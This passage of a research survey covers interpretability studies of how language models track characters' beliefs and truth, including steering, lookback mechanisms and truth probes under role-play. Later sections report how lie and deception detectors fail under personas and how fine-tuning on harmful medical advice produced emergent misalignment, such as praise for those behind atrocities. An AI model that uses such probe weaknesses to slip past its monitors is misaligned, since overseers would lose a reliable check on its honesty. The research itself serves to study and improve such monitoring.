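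Adding the direction for the character's own view had no effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal for the oracle's view overpowers it. The last direction worked, but it is also the direction for "the statement is false and the character missed the change". Adding it to every story may just push the model to treat every character as uninformed, which would help with false beliefs and hurt with true ones. Accuracy did rise on false beliefs and fall on true ones, although Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the loss to answers in an invalid format. The share of stories with both versions right hardly changed in DeepSeek but nearly doubled in Mistral, so in Mistral the steering did more than bias the model towards treating characters as uninformed.

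The direction also worked on ToMi, a set of stories written to a different template, where it raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions from 63.8 to 71.0 per cent. Mistral's score on a general knowledge test did not change. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that linear probes can also read other people's beliefs from attention heads in models that process images as well as text.

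The results of Zhu and colleagues show that the model has the information it needs to separate the two perspectives. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), takes them to mean that the model "keeps the two perspectives apart". But the probes read whether a character would agree with a given statement, and the steering shifts a choice between two given answers. Neither establishes whether the model stores "oat milk" as what Noor believes is in the pitcher, or where it does so.

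### How a lookback works

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the whole route from a story to an answer about a belief. Their account depends on how an attention head chooses what to move. At each position t the head computes a query vector qₜ. At each earlier position s it computes a key vector kₛ and a value vector vₛ. The weight that position t gives to position s is proportional to

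exp(qₜ · kₛ / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The head adds up the value vectors in proportion to these weights, transforms the sum linearly, and adds it to the residual stream at t. So a position receives information from an earlier one when its query matches the earlier key.

In a *lookback*, the network copies one piece of reference information to two positions. The earlier copy, the *address*, lies next to some content, the *payload*, and the later copy is the *pointer*. When an attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key, the two match, and the head copies the payload to the later position. Similarly, a library writes the same shelf mark on a book and on a reader's slip. Prakash and colleagues suggest that training would produce this arrangement because a model reads a story before it receives any question about it, so labelling the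 contents for later retrieval is more practical than working out every possible answer in advance.

They tested the idea on their own set of stories, CausalToM. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must say what Bob or Carla believes one of the containers holds. Instructions before the story explain that a character forms a belief only by acting or by watching, and that the model should answer "unknown" when the character has no belief. The names, containers and drinks come from lists of 103, 21 and 23 items, and a researcher can change any of them without making the story incoherent. That isn't possible in BigToM. For example, a BigToM story about a flood that follows the opening of a gate no longer makes sense if the gate stays shut.

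The reference information in these stories consists of *ordering IDs*, which mark whether something is the first or second of its kind. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first container, and beer is the first drink. For the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", Prakash and colleagues find the following steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

1. In layers 20 to 34, the positions of the names and containers in the story carry their ordering IDs.
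2. In layers 33 to 38, the position of each drink carries the IDs of its character and container as an address, and the drink's own ID as a payload. The position of "coffee" thus holds "second character, second container" together with "second drink".
3. The words "Carla" and "cup" in the question pass the same two IDs to the last token by layer 34. They match the address at "coffee", and the last token receives "second drink". Prakash and colleagues call this the *binding lookback*.
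4. From layer 34 to layer 52 the last token carries "second drink". Between layers 52 and 56 it uses this as a pointer and fetches the word "coffee" in the *answer lookback*.

### From coffee to beer

Prakash and colleagues tested the fourth step's odd prediction with an interchange intervention. They paired the story above with a second one that used new drinks and reversed the order of the characters and containers, so Carla fills her cup with tea before Bob fills his bottle. The question is the same for both stories, and the correct answer is "coffee" for the first and "tea" for the second.

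The experiment copied the residual stream at the last token (the colon after "Answer") from the second story into the first, one layer at a time. If the copied vector contains the word the model is about to produce, the output should change from "coffee" to "tea". If it contains only an ordering ID, that ID refers to the first drink, because tea comes first in the second story. The first drink in the first story is beer, so the model should answer "beer", which is the wrong answer to the first story and doesn't occur in the second.

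Copying the vector at any layer from 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer". Copying it after layer 56 produced "tea" in every one of the 80 cases. The same change occurred when Prakash and colleagues copied only a *subspace*, meaning a limited set of directions, instead of the whole vector. They computed

h_new = W h_c + (I − W) h_o

where h_o is the vector from the original run, h_c the vector from the other story, I the identity matrix, and W a matrix that keeps only the chosen directions. They learned which directions to choose from separate examples.

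Prakash and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks, and still found the pattern that the lookbacks predict. The third drink makes this result harder to explain as a random error, which could produce either of two wrong drinks. In the story with only two drinks, any disturbance that stops the model from answering "coffee" might make it answer "beer".

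Two more interventions support the earlier steps. In the first, the researchers reversed the order of the story's two sentences without changing any words, and exchanged the vectors at the drink positions. In layers 33 to 38, this switched the answer to the other drink, as expected if those positions hold addresses and ordering IDs. In the second, they exchanged the vectors at the names and containers, which changed the answer only when they held the drink positions fixed. Otherwise, the pointer and the address changed together, so they still matched and led to the original answer.

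The third mechanism, the *visibility lookback*, operates when the text adds that one character can watch the other. Bob believes the cup contains coffee if he can observe Carla; otherwise the answer is "unknown". Prakash and colleagues took a story in which Bob sees nothing and inserted vectors from a matching story in which he can observe Carla. Inserting them at the sentence about who sees whom changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, while inserting them at the question worked only after layer 31. Between these ranges neither edit worked alone, but making both together worked at every layer from 10 on. This fits the idea that the sentence and the question carry matching copies of a reference, so editing only one breaks the match. Prakash and colleagues think the lookback fetches the ordering ID of the character Bob watches, though this is less certain.

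### How far the lookbacks support answer-time assembly

For most of the computation, the last token contains a reference to the place in the story where the model can find Carla's belief about the cup, not the belief itself. At layer 40, the model doesn't yet use the drink itself at that token, so an edit that inserts "tea" there would be in the wrong form. The presence of a reference is good evidence for answer-time assembly, and it fits what Tang and colleagues found for boxes. The position of "coffee" does hold a record tying the drink to Carla, which a defender of the speaker-relative hypothesis could call a stored value of a kind. But such records are scattered over the text, and they tie each drink to the person who poured it. Prakash and colleagues found no place where the model gathers what Carla believes into a representation of her mind.

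The CausalToM stories are a poor test of whether the model also stores the facts separately from the characters' beliefs. Whenever the correct answer names a drink, that drink really is in the container. A character who missed an event has no belief about it, so the correct answer is "unknown" rather than an outdated drink. A model with a single world state and a record of who saw what would give the same answers. None of the questions are about what the container really holds.

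BigToM includes false beliefs, and Prakash and colleagues repeated part of their work on it. They copied the last token's vector from a story about a book into an unrelated story about milk. Copying it at layers 33 to 51 changed the answer from "almond milk" to "oat milk", the other option in the milk story. Copying it after layer 59 changed the answer to "thrilling plot", the answer to the book story. Edits to the sentence about what the character saw also had much the same effects as in CausalToM. However, the directions that carried the pointer differed significantly between the two datasets. The model thus seems to use the same procedure on both, but researchers can't assume that directions found on one will work on the other. Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because BigToM doesn't allow all the paired stories that their method needs.

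The other replications are encouraging within the same narrow range. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct showed the same pattern on CausalToM, although Prakash and colleagues copied only whole vectors in these models. They chose the three models because each answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly both with and without statements about visibility. Most of the other models they tried did not meet this standard. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, scored 72 per cent without such statements and 31 per cent with them. They also ran the interventions only on stories that the model answered correctly, so the results show how a capable model succeeds but little about how models fail. None of the three models could reliably handle visibility in stories with three characters.

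Nothing in a CausalToM story changes once a container is full, whereas false-belief stories usually depend on a change. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama uses a similar lookback when an instruction puts a new object into a box. When an instruction removes an object, the model instead attaches a tag that suppresses the object's name everywhere, which causes errors. They also cite Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that ordering IDs combine at least three ways of binding, which vary with the context. The clean division into "first" and "second" may therefore be partly a product of very short stories.

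### Asking about the fact as well as the belief

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, test whether a model can report both a character's belief and the fact that contradicts it, which CausalToM does not test. A typical text is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The order of the two sentences varies at random, so a model can't succeed by repeating the last colour. They tested models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 families, mostly base models that needed a few worked examples first. The models gave the believed colour in 82 to 100 per cent of belief questions and the true colour in at most 3 per cent. These results rule out the strict single-world hypothesis for these texts.

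They then searched for a small subspace that controls the answer to the belief question, meaning that copying it from a text about a different colour changes the answer to that colour. A subspace fitted only to belief questions also controlled answers about reality, with 87 to 95 per cent of its original effect in the three main models. Steele and colleagues conclude that believed and true colours go into one shared "value slot", which doesn't mark them as belief or fact. Yet in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe on the colour words distinguished belief sentences from reality sentences perfectly. The activations therefore contain an easily decoded mark, but it isn't part of the subspace that sets the answer. However, Steele and colleagues describe doing the copying at the moment of answering. The subspace at that point may contain little more than the word the model is about to produce,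 which would look the same for both questions however the model had stored the colours earlier.

In their second experiment, Steele and colleagues copied a small subspace of the last token's vector from a text about another object in another colour, such as one saying that someone believes a hat is green. They inserted it into the unfinished sentence "The cup is", which the models usually complete with the true colour, red. The answer would become "green" if the subspace carried a colour, or "blue", the believed colour of the cup, if it carried an instruction to report the belief. The models switched to the believed colour in every case. A matching subspace from a text about reality made them answer belief questions with the true colour just as reliably.

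The two subspaces, which Steele and colleagues call "routers", are largely separate. Using one in place of the other recovered at most 28 per cent of the effect in any model. The models also rely on them in ordinary use. When Steele and colleagues removed the belief router from OLMo-2 without copying anything in, accuracy on belief questions fell from 95.6 per cent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size made almost no difference.

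The routers show that the question's position determines whose view the model reports. They don't show whether the model had already stored a value for each view, because a model with separate stored values would also need a signal at the question to choose between them. Steele and colleagues think the model rereads the value from the text when it needs it. They suspect that the router is related to the pointer in a lookback, but haven't run the tests on attention queries and keys that would confirm it.

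Another of their experiments tests beliefs that the model must infer, like Sally's, rather than stated ones like Marta's. In these texts Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing whom Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief in about 99 per cent of cases. In the base models, a subspace fitted to stated beliefs also controlled these inferred beliefs, with at least 74 per cent of its original effect. So a model may work out stated and inferred beliefs differently but represent them in much the same form.

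Steele and colleagues used three sentence templates and a handful of colours, and the phrase "in reality" marks the fact far more explicitly than most stories do. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, only one of five samples of texts met the study's accuracy requirements, compared with all five on the 14-billion-parameter model. One control also failed on Qwen. Copying a belief router into a question that already asked about a belief should have had no effect, but it disrupted some answers.

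### Belief probes under changed prompts

A representation of a character's belief should survive rewording that keeps the meaning. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) tested this by probing models of different sizes and kinds of training under several prompts, with control tasks to check that the probes weren't succeeding just because the vectors were large. Probes for characters' beliefs did better on larger and fine-tuned models, but even prompt changes that kept the meaning could lower their accuracy. An earlier workshop paper from the same project, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (Bortoletto, 2024), reports the same sensitivity to changes that should have helped. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that representations of the all-knowing view are fairly stable, and that the fragility mainly affects representations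 of other people's beliefs. This matches the gap between 97.8 and 78.3 per cent in Zhu and colleagues' probes.

The causal results show some signs of stability. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router that Steele and colleagues had fitted to texts with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced". They found less stability with second-order beliefs, which are one character's beliefs about what another believes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 88 per cent of questions about such beliefs correctly when the story stated the belief directly. When the belief concerned an object that someone had moved, accuracy fell to between 57 and 65 per cent, and the model mostly guessed from the order in which the places appeared.

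A poor score doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B got 9 per cent of second-order questions right with a plain prompt and nearly all of them right with a prompt that led it through the two steps. Researchers should therefore check that the model can do the task with the prompt in use before they interpret a failed edit.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) found in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* that models trained to reason before they answer handle altered prompts and stories consistently better. They attribute this to the models finding the solution more reliably, not to a new kind of reasoning about minds. Such models complicate causal tests, because a model that writes "Marta did not see him move the key" before it answers can infer her belief from that sentence. Editing the story's activations after that may not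 change the answer.

### Choosing pairs of texts

A causal test needs pairs of texts in which the fact and each character's belief are different words, arranged so that each hypothesis predicts a different word after the same swap. In the coffee experiment, a pointer led to "beer" and a finished answer led to "tea". The following pair does the same for a fact and two beliefs.

- **Text that receives the edit:** Ann believes the key is in the jar. Ben believes the key is in the drawer. In fact the key is in the basket. Where does Ann believe the key is?
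- **Text that supplies the activations:** In fact the key is in the sack. Ann believes the key is in the tin. Ben believes the key is in the bowl. Where does Ben believe the key is?

The researcher copies the last token's vector from the second text into the first, one layer at a time, and records the answer.

| Answer after the swap | What the copied vector probably carried |
|---|---|
| Jar | Nothing that affects the answer |
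| Sack | A single location for the key, as the strict single-world hypothesis predicts |
| Tin | Separate values for Ann and Ben, from which the model took Ann's, as the speaker-relative hypothesis predicts |
| Basket | A reference to the third place mentioned, as answer-time assembly predicts |
| Drawer | An instruction to report Ben's view, which either of the last two hypotheses allows |
| Bowl | The finished answer to the second question |

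"Bowl" should appear in the last layers under any hypothesis, since the model must eventually produce a word, so the informative answers are those from earlier layers. If the researcher had kept the same order in both texts, "drawer" would have been both Ben's belief and the second place mentioned. If Ben had been right about the key in the second text, "bowl" would have been both the key's actual location and his belief.

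Before any edit, the model must correctly answer questions about the fact, Ann's belief and Ben's belief for both texts. The order of the sentences should vary across pairs so that no perspective always comes first or last. Some further texts should contain a character whose belief is true. Otherwise a model could pass by avoiding whatever word follows "in fact", without tracking what anybody believes.

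## Telling the model's usual answer from a role it is playing

A model reads about the characters in a false-belief story, but it also speaks in a role itself. This role is usually the assistant that its developers trained, but a user can ask the model to answer as Aristotle. It then says that the Sun goes round the Earth, although as the assistant it says the opposite. A *truth probe*, fitted to separate true statements from false ones, gives "the Earth goes round the Sun" a score in either role. Changing the role tests whether the score reflects the model's usual answer, in which case it should stay the same, or what the current speaker would say, in which case it should change.

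Fitting the probe doesn't settle which reading is right, because researchers normally fit it on plain statements with no special role in play, where the two readings coincide. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual answer without a probe, as the position the model consistently takes as the default assistant when it has no incentive to lie. To establish that position, the researchers asked the assistant each question five times.

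### An unsupervised search that found Alice's opinion

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to fit a truth probe without any labels. CCS turns each yes-no question into two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No", and removes the average difference between the two endings from the activations. It then looks for a probe p that makes this sum small over all the questions:

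[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is small when the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" add up to 1. The second penalises a probe for giving both answers a probability near one half. The hope was that few properties other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-no property of a question satisfies CCS's two conditions. Let h be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term is then (h − h)², and the second is the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h. Both are zero, so a probe that detects only whether the letter count is even gets a perfect score. In practice, the property CCS finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

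Their experiments with the model Chinchilla-70B show how easily this goes wrong. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each text, the unsupervised probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50 per cent. In a more natural version, the text introduced Alice as an expert on reviews and gave her opinion, also chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

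A third experiment did not state Alice's opinion. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and worked examples explained that Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The researchers trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values. Almost half of them gave Alice's wrong answer for companies, while CCS remained fairly accurate on other topics.

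These results don't establish that the model stores Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the film experiment, a probe could just detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word after "I think it is". They also found that ordinary logistic regression, trained with correct labels, worked well in all their experiments, so in 2023 it was reasonable to think that labels would solve the problem.

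### A truth direction that reverses during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on labelled answers and followed its scores through whole conversations. Most of their results come from Gemma 3 27B, a model trained to follow instructions. They collected yes-no questions about basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and paired each question with both "Yes" and "No", as if the model had given each answer. They recorded the residual stream at the answer token and fitted a logistic regression to separate factual from non-factual answers. They call the direction this regression uses the *factuality direction*.

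Reading at the answer token allowed them to score both answers to a question, including one the model would never give. They summarised the scores as a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

The sum is over the questions q, where a⁺ is the factual answer, a⁻ is the other answer, and φ is the classifier's score in log-odds. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 for the question about sound, that question adds 5 to the margin. A negative margin means that the wrong answers have a higher total score than the right ones.

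The first direction that Lampinen and colleagues fitted failed a simple check. A user announces that it is opposite day and asks for reversed answers, and two examples follow. Within these three turns, the margin for new science questions became negative. The researchers suspected that the direction tracked which reply would be correct behaviour, so they fitted it again with opposite-day versions of the questions among the training examples, still labelled by the facts. On opposite day the model gave the factually correct answer to only 11.8 per cent of the generic questions, so a direction that tracked only the model's likely reply would have fitted these examples badly.

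The new direction still reversed in two longer conversations. In one, which had been published, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. Gemma had written neither, but the researchers replayed them as though it had. In both, the margin for questions on the conversation's topic became negative, while the margin for generic facts changed little. The percentage of questions the model answered correctly changed in much the same way.

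| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | 0 |

Philosophers might dispute which answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences) is factual. The questions about chakras are less open to dispute, and the reversal occurred with them too.

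Several variations suggest that the role causes the change. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed an argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the scores switched back and forth with the speaker. A conversation that Gemma took part in produced much the same reversal as a replayed one. After the chakra conversation, they added one exchange in which the user asks for a review of the earlier replies and the chatbot criticises them. The margin moved a long way back, though it didn't become positive again. They conclude that the model is playing a part, as in the role-play account, and that its underlying knowledge has not changed.

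The effect was much smaller when the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model supplied one. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun barely changed the scores for questions about its subject. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and has the same name as the model being tested, had somewhat more effect, but far less than the conversation about consciousness. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the stories differ from the conversations in content as well as in who is speaking.

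The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. This may be because small models make less use of a long context. Qwen3 14B also showed the reversal on opposite day, but it answered only 52.2 per cent of the consciousness questions correctly without any conversation, so the rest of the tests had no stable baseline.

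The steady margin for generic facts does not show that the direction still tracks the model's usual answers. The assistant and the role agree about such facts, since a chatbot that claims to be a god has no reason to deny that sound needs a medium. A direction that followed the current speaker would therefore also produce a steady margin. The researchers also chose the layer partly for how well it separated generic facts in these same conversations, although the results were similar across many layers.

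They then tested whether *steering* has the same effect at different points in a conversation. They fitted a separate direction, at the token before the answer, to predict whether the factual answer is "Yes". Adding this direction made the model say "Yes" more often when there was no conversation in the context. After the chakra conversation, adding it pushed answers to the chakra questions towards "No". On the consciousness questions, the effect was similar before and after the conversation. So a researcher who validates an edit on short prompts can't assume that its effect will stay the same later in a conversation, or that it will reverse. These interventions also don't show that the factuality direction causes anything, because they used a different direction at a different token.

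### Historical characters and a direction that barely moves

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, come close to the opposite conclusion. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 historical personas, ten of them real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five of them types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each persona they generated 120 *era-believed* statements, which are false but would have been accepted by the persona, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They matched these by topic with 120 *era-false* statements, which are also false but would have been rejected by the persona. A probe that reads the model's usual answer should treat both kinds alike, whatever the role.

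They fitted their probe on 800 true and 800 false plain statements. To score a new statement, they placed it in the user's turn and read the residual stream at its last token. They report the results on two scales that can't be compared directly.

On the raw scale, a score is the probe's log-odds that a statement is true. Let Δ be the change in the average score when the model adopts the persona. The *protection gap* is

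gap = Δ(era-believed) − Δ(era-false)

With only a prompt describing the persona, the gap at layer 56 of Llama was +0.86, and it was positive for all 15 personas. A gap can be positive even when both era-believed and era-false statements score lower than before. At layer 30, where Sturgeon and colleagues give the separate changes, the prompt lowered era-believed statements by 0.91 and era-false ones by 1.88, so the gap was −0.91 − (−1.88) = +0.97. These figures are enough to show why a positive gap should not be read as belief, but their exact values are unreliable. The probe was fitted on text without chat formatting, and at layer 30 it ranked chat-formatted true and false statements no better than chance. At layer 56, a true statement outscored a false one 92 per cent of the time.

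The calibrated scale sets the average ordinary false statement at 0 and the average ordinary true one at 1. If s(x) is the raw score of statement x, and m_F and m_T are the averages for false and true statements, the calibrated score is

c(x) = (s(x) − m_F) / (m_T − m_F)

A *lift* is the change in this score after an intervention. A lift of 1 would raise the score of an average false statement to that of an average true one.

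The researchers measured lifts after three kinds of training. In persona fine-tuning, the model learned from 300 questions and answers in character. In character training, the model learned to prefer answers that follow a written description of the character's voice and worldview, and then trained on the character's descriptions of itself. The third kind fine-tuned the model on harmful medical advice and produced *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics too.

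| Training | False statements scored | Lift in Llama 3.3 70B | Lift in Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | Era-believed | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Character training | Era-believed | +0.124 | +0.089 |
| Emergent misalignment | Denial of atrocities and praise for those responsible | +0.28 | +0.15 |

Persona fine-tuning produced a raw gap of +0.93 but a calibrated lift of only +0.05 in the same Llama models, so most of the difference between large and small figures comes from the scale and the comparison used. Prompting Qwen produced a calibrated gap of +0.033, with positive gaps for 9 of 15 personas. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompting and persona fine-tuning change what the model says but barely change its representation of truth. Tests of whether the fine-tuned models would stand by the claims when challenged also supported this conclusion.

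The ranking of the three kinds of training is less certain than it looks in the table. The +0.28 figure is an average of the two categories of statement, out of thirteen, that rose most. The other eleven rose by 0.01 to 0.16, close to the range for character training. Also, the paper first presents +0.124 as a lift but later gives the same number as a gap between era-believed and era-false statements at layer 30.

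The size of the gap also depends on the probe. At layer 56, the gap after character training was +0.04 with the original probe and calibration, +0.39 with the original direction but new averages for true and false statements, and +0.201 with a probe refitted on the trained model. The gap was positive each time, but its size varied about tenfold with the measuring procedure, so it is weak evidence of how deeply a model has taken on a worldview.

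In Llama, some of the protection gap does not depend on the persona. When the context contained 32 questions and answers about the persona's life, without naming the person, the gap was +0.88. It was still +0.67 with facts about the other personas and +0.33 with neutral questions and answers, such as ones about the climate of Antarctica. In Qwen, only the matching biography gave a positive gap.

### Why the findings seem to disagree

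Lampinen and colleagues check whether the wrong answer to a question comes to score higher than the right one, while Sturgeon and colleagues check whether one kind of false statement loses less than another, or how far it moves towards the true ones. A role could change the scores of many statements without making any false statement score higher than a true one, which would leave both the protection gap and the margin positive. But this can't be the whole explanation, since the margin did become negative in Gemma, and calibrated lifts of a few hundredths in Llama suggest that nothing comparable happened there.

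The length of the conversation explains little of the change in scores. In the replayed argument the scores switched from one message to the next, and the opposite-day conversation took only three turns. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) changed a probe's readings with a single sentence. They fitted truth probes on uncontroversial statements with no persona, then told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican. With no persona, the linear probe gave contested claims typical of liberals a median probability of truth of 86 per cent. The median rose to 98 per cent under the liberal persona and fell well below 50 per cent under the conservative one. Accuracy on uncontroversial statements stayed high, although for one kind of probe it dropped from 97 to 88 per cent under the conservative persona.

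Topic is a more likely explanation. Claims about election fraud or chakras may start closer to the boundary between true and false, so a smaller shift would move them across it. Gemma answered 77.8 per cent of the chakra questions correctly before any conversation, against 99.0 per cent of the generic ones. By contrast, most of the statements about Darwin's or Curie's era contradict settled science. Kozlowski and colleagues also found that many conservative claims stayed on the false side even under the conservative persona, and the model rarely denied climate change in that role either. The probe may therefore have tracked what the model would say in the role.

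But probes can be unreliable even on settled facts. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, about matters such as the shape of the Earth and the Moon landing. For each question, they got one answer from the default assistant and one from a persona that denies the fact, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. They then tested eight existing probes for truth, lying or deception. Many of the probes failed to identify the false answers, particularly when both answers appeared under the same persona prompt.

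The token where the researcher reads the activations could matter because a statement in the user's turn is something the model has been told, whereas a "Yes" in the assistant's turn is the role's own reply. The activations at the last token of the user's statement need not reflect whether the role would agree with it. Kozlowski and colleagues found that the political personas changed the relations between concepts in the activations about twice as much at the last token of the prompt as in an average over all the prompt's tokens after the persona instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues also raise the placement of statements as a weakness in the study of historical personas, since it leaves open whether the model would have made these statements itself.

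Sturgeon and colleagues report, however, that their results didn't change significantly when they moved the statements to the assistant's turn. They give no figures for this check, but if it is right, placement alone doesn't explain the difference. Even in the assistant's turn, a statement differs from an answer to a question. The factuality direction in Gemma came from answers such as "Yes", which have no content without the question before them. It may therefore partly encode whether a reply suits the conversation so far, with an exception learned for opposite day. The probe for the historical personas came from plain statements that didn't answer a question.

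To separate these explanations, a researcher could turn the era-believed statements into yes-no questions and put them to one model in one role. They could score each claim both as a statement in the user's turn and as an answer in the assistant's turn, using probes fitted on both formats, and see how much of the disagreement remains. So far, the evidence supports only the conclusion that some directions that separate true from false under the default assistant follow the current role on some topics, and that a high score on ordinary facts does not show whether a direction will do this.

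### Fitting and checking the probe in every role

A causal test should fit and check its truth probe under every role that appears in the test. The statements must include some that the role accepts and the default assistant rejects, and some that the role rejects and the assistant accepts. For a model that plays a Ptolemaic astronomer, four kinds of statement are enough.

| Statement | Usual answer | Astronomer's answer |
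|---|---|---|
| The Moon goes round the Earth | True | True |
| The Earth goes round the Sun | True | False |
| The Sun goes round the Earth | False | True |
| Saturn is nearer to the Earth than the Moon is | False | False |

Suppose a probe always matches the astronomer's view, and the researcher grades it against the model's usual answers. It is wrong on exactly the disputed statements. If these make up a share d of the test, its accuracy is 1 − d, so it scores 95 per cent and looks excellent when 5 per cent of the statements are disputed. With equal numbers of all four kinds of statement, it scores 50 per cent. The researcher should report accuracy on the disputed statements separately, where this probe would score zero.

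Both columns of labels should come from the model being tested. The researcher asks each question several times, both of the default assistant and of the model in the role, and keeps the questions with stable answers. Kozlowski and colleagues instead relied on another model's guesses about which claims liberals and conservatives would endorse, so a claim might have failed to move simply because Llama doesn't accept it in that role.

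True and false answers must also appear under the same role prompt. If all the false answers come from the astronomer and all the true ones from the assistant, a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. von Klinski and colleagues avoid this by inserting both the assistant's answer and the persona's after the persona prompt. They also built three tests that separate truth from something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model must write the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The other two separate truth from the more likely answer and from the persona's private belief. All eight existing probes failed at least one test. Better training examples can help. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts together with answers that conflict with instructions, passed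 all three tests and also separated true from false answers best under the personas.

Adding one unusual role to the training examples isn't enough. The factuality direction in Gemma was fitted on examples that included opposite day, and it still reversed in the conversation about chakras. To claim that a probe works in roles it was not fitted on, a researcher should hold out at least one role for testing.

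Generic statements whose truth or falsity nobody in the test disputes serve as a control. They show whether the probe still works when the model plays a role, but not whose view the probe reads. Researchers should report the average scores of these statements for each role, along with the accuracy. If true and false statements both score lower in a role but remain well separated, researchers can set a new threshold for that role. If they no longer separate, the probe is unusable in that role, and a reversal on the disputed statements has no clear meaning.

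Any edit has to pass the same checks at several points in the conversation. Suppose the probe reads the usual answer while the model plays the astronomer, and the researcher reverses its value for "The Earth goes round the Sun". The astronomer's reply should stay the same. When the user ends the role and asks the assistant, the reply should change, provided that the model still uses the edited activations. If the astronomer's reply also changes, the edit has altered something the model uses to play the role, and the direction can't be used to change the usual answer separately. If neither reply changes, the model may have recomputed the assistant's answer when the user asked.

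## Testing with fiction

"Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is false of our world, because Frodo never existed, yet readers of *The Lord of the Rings* would rightly call it true. Whether a claim counts as true therefore depends on who is speaking and on its *frame*, the way the text presents it, for instance as an assertion, as fiction, as a supposition or as somebody's report. Models encounter many fictional sentences in training. Alex Reisner found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training data of Meta's LLaMA model were fiction (cited in Roland and So, 2026, *Generative AI & Fictionality*). A probe fitted to plain assertions might give high scores to claims that are true of our world, to claims that are true in the story, or to claims that are common in text.

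### The silent "in the story"

Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, proposed that someone who says "Frodo carried the Ring" usually means "In *The Lord of the Rings*, Frodo carried the Ring". The added phrase is an *operator*, an expression that turns one sentence into another with its own truth value. The sentence is false without the operator and true with it, so there is no contradiction.

Lewis analysed the operator with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Take all the worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact, and keep those that differ least from our own. If C_f is the set of worlds that remain for a fiction f, then

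"In the fiction f, A" is true if A is true in every world in C_f.

This explains why much of the real world carries over into a story. The boathouse passage doesn't mention that the constable has a heart, but a world in which he had none would differ from ours more than the story requires, so he has one in every world in C_f. It also explains why a story leaves many questions unanswered. Marta's coat is grey in some of these worlds and red in others, so neither colour is true in the story. Beverley, Logan and Smith (2025), in *Unreal Patterns*, give the example of the eye colour of Superman's grandmother's grandfather. If Superman existed, this ancestor's eyes would have a colour, but no author has specified it.

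The information state that Li and colleagues used for their labels would leave it unknown whether the constable has a heart, because a text that doesn't mention his heart is compatible with his having none. Lewis's set of worlds is smaller, so more claims are true in every world in it.

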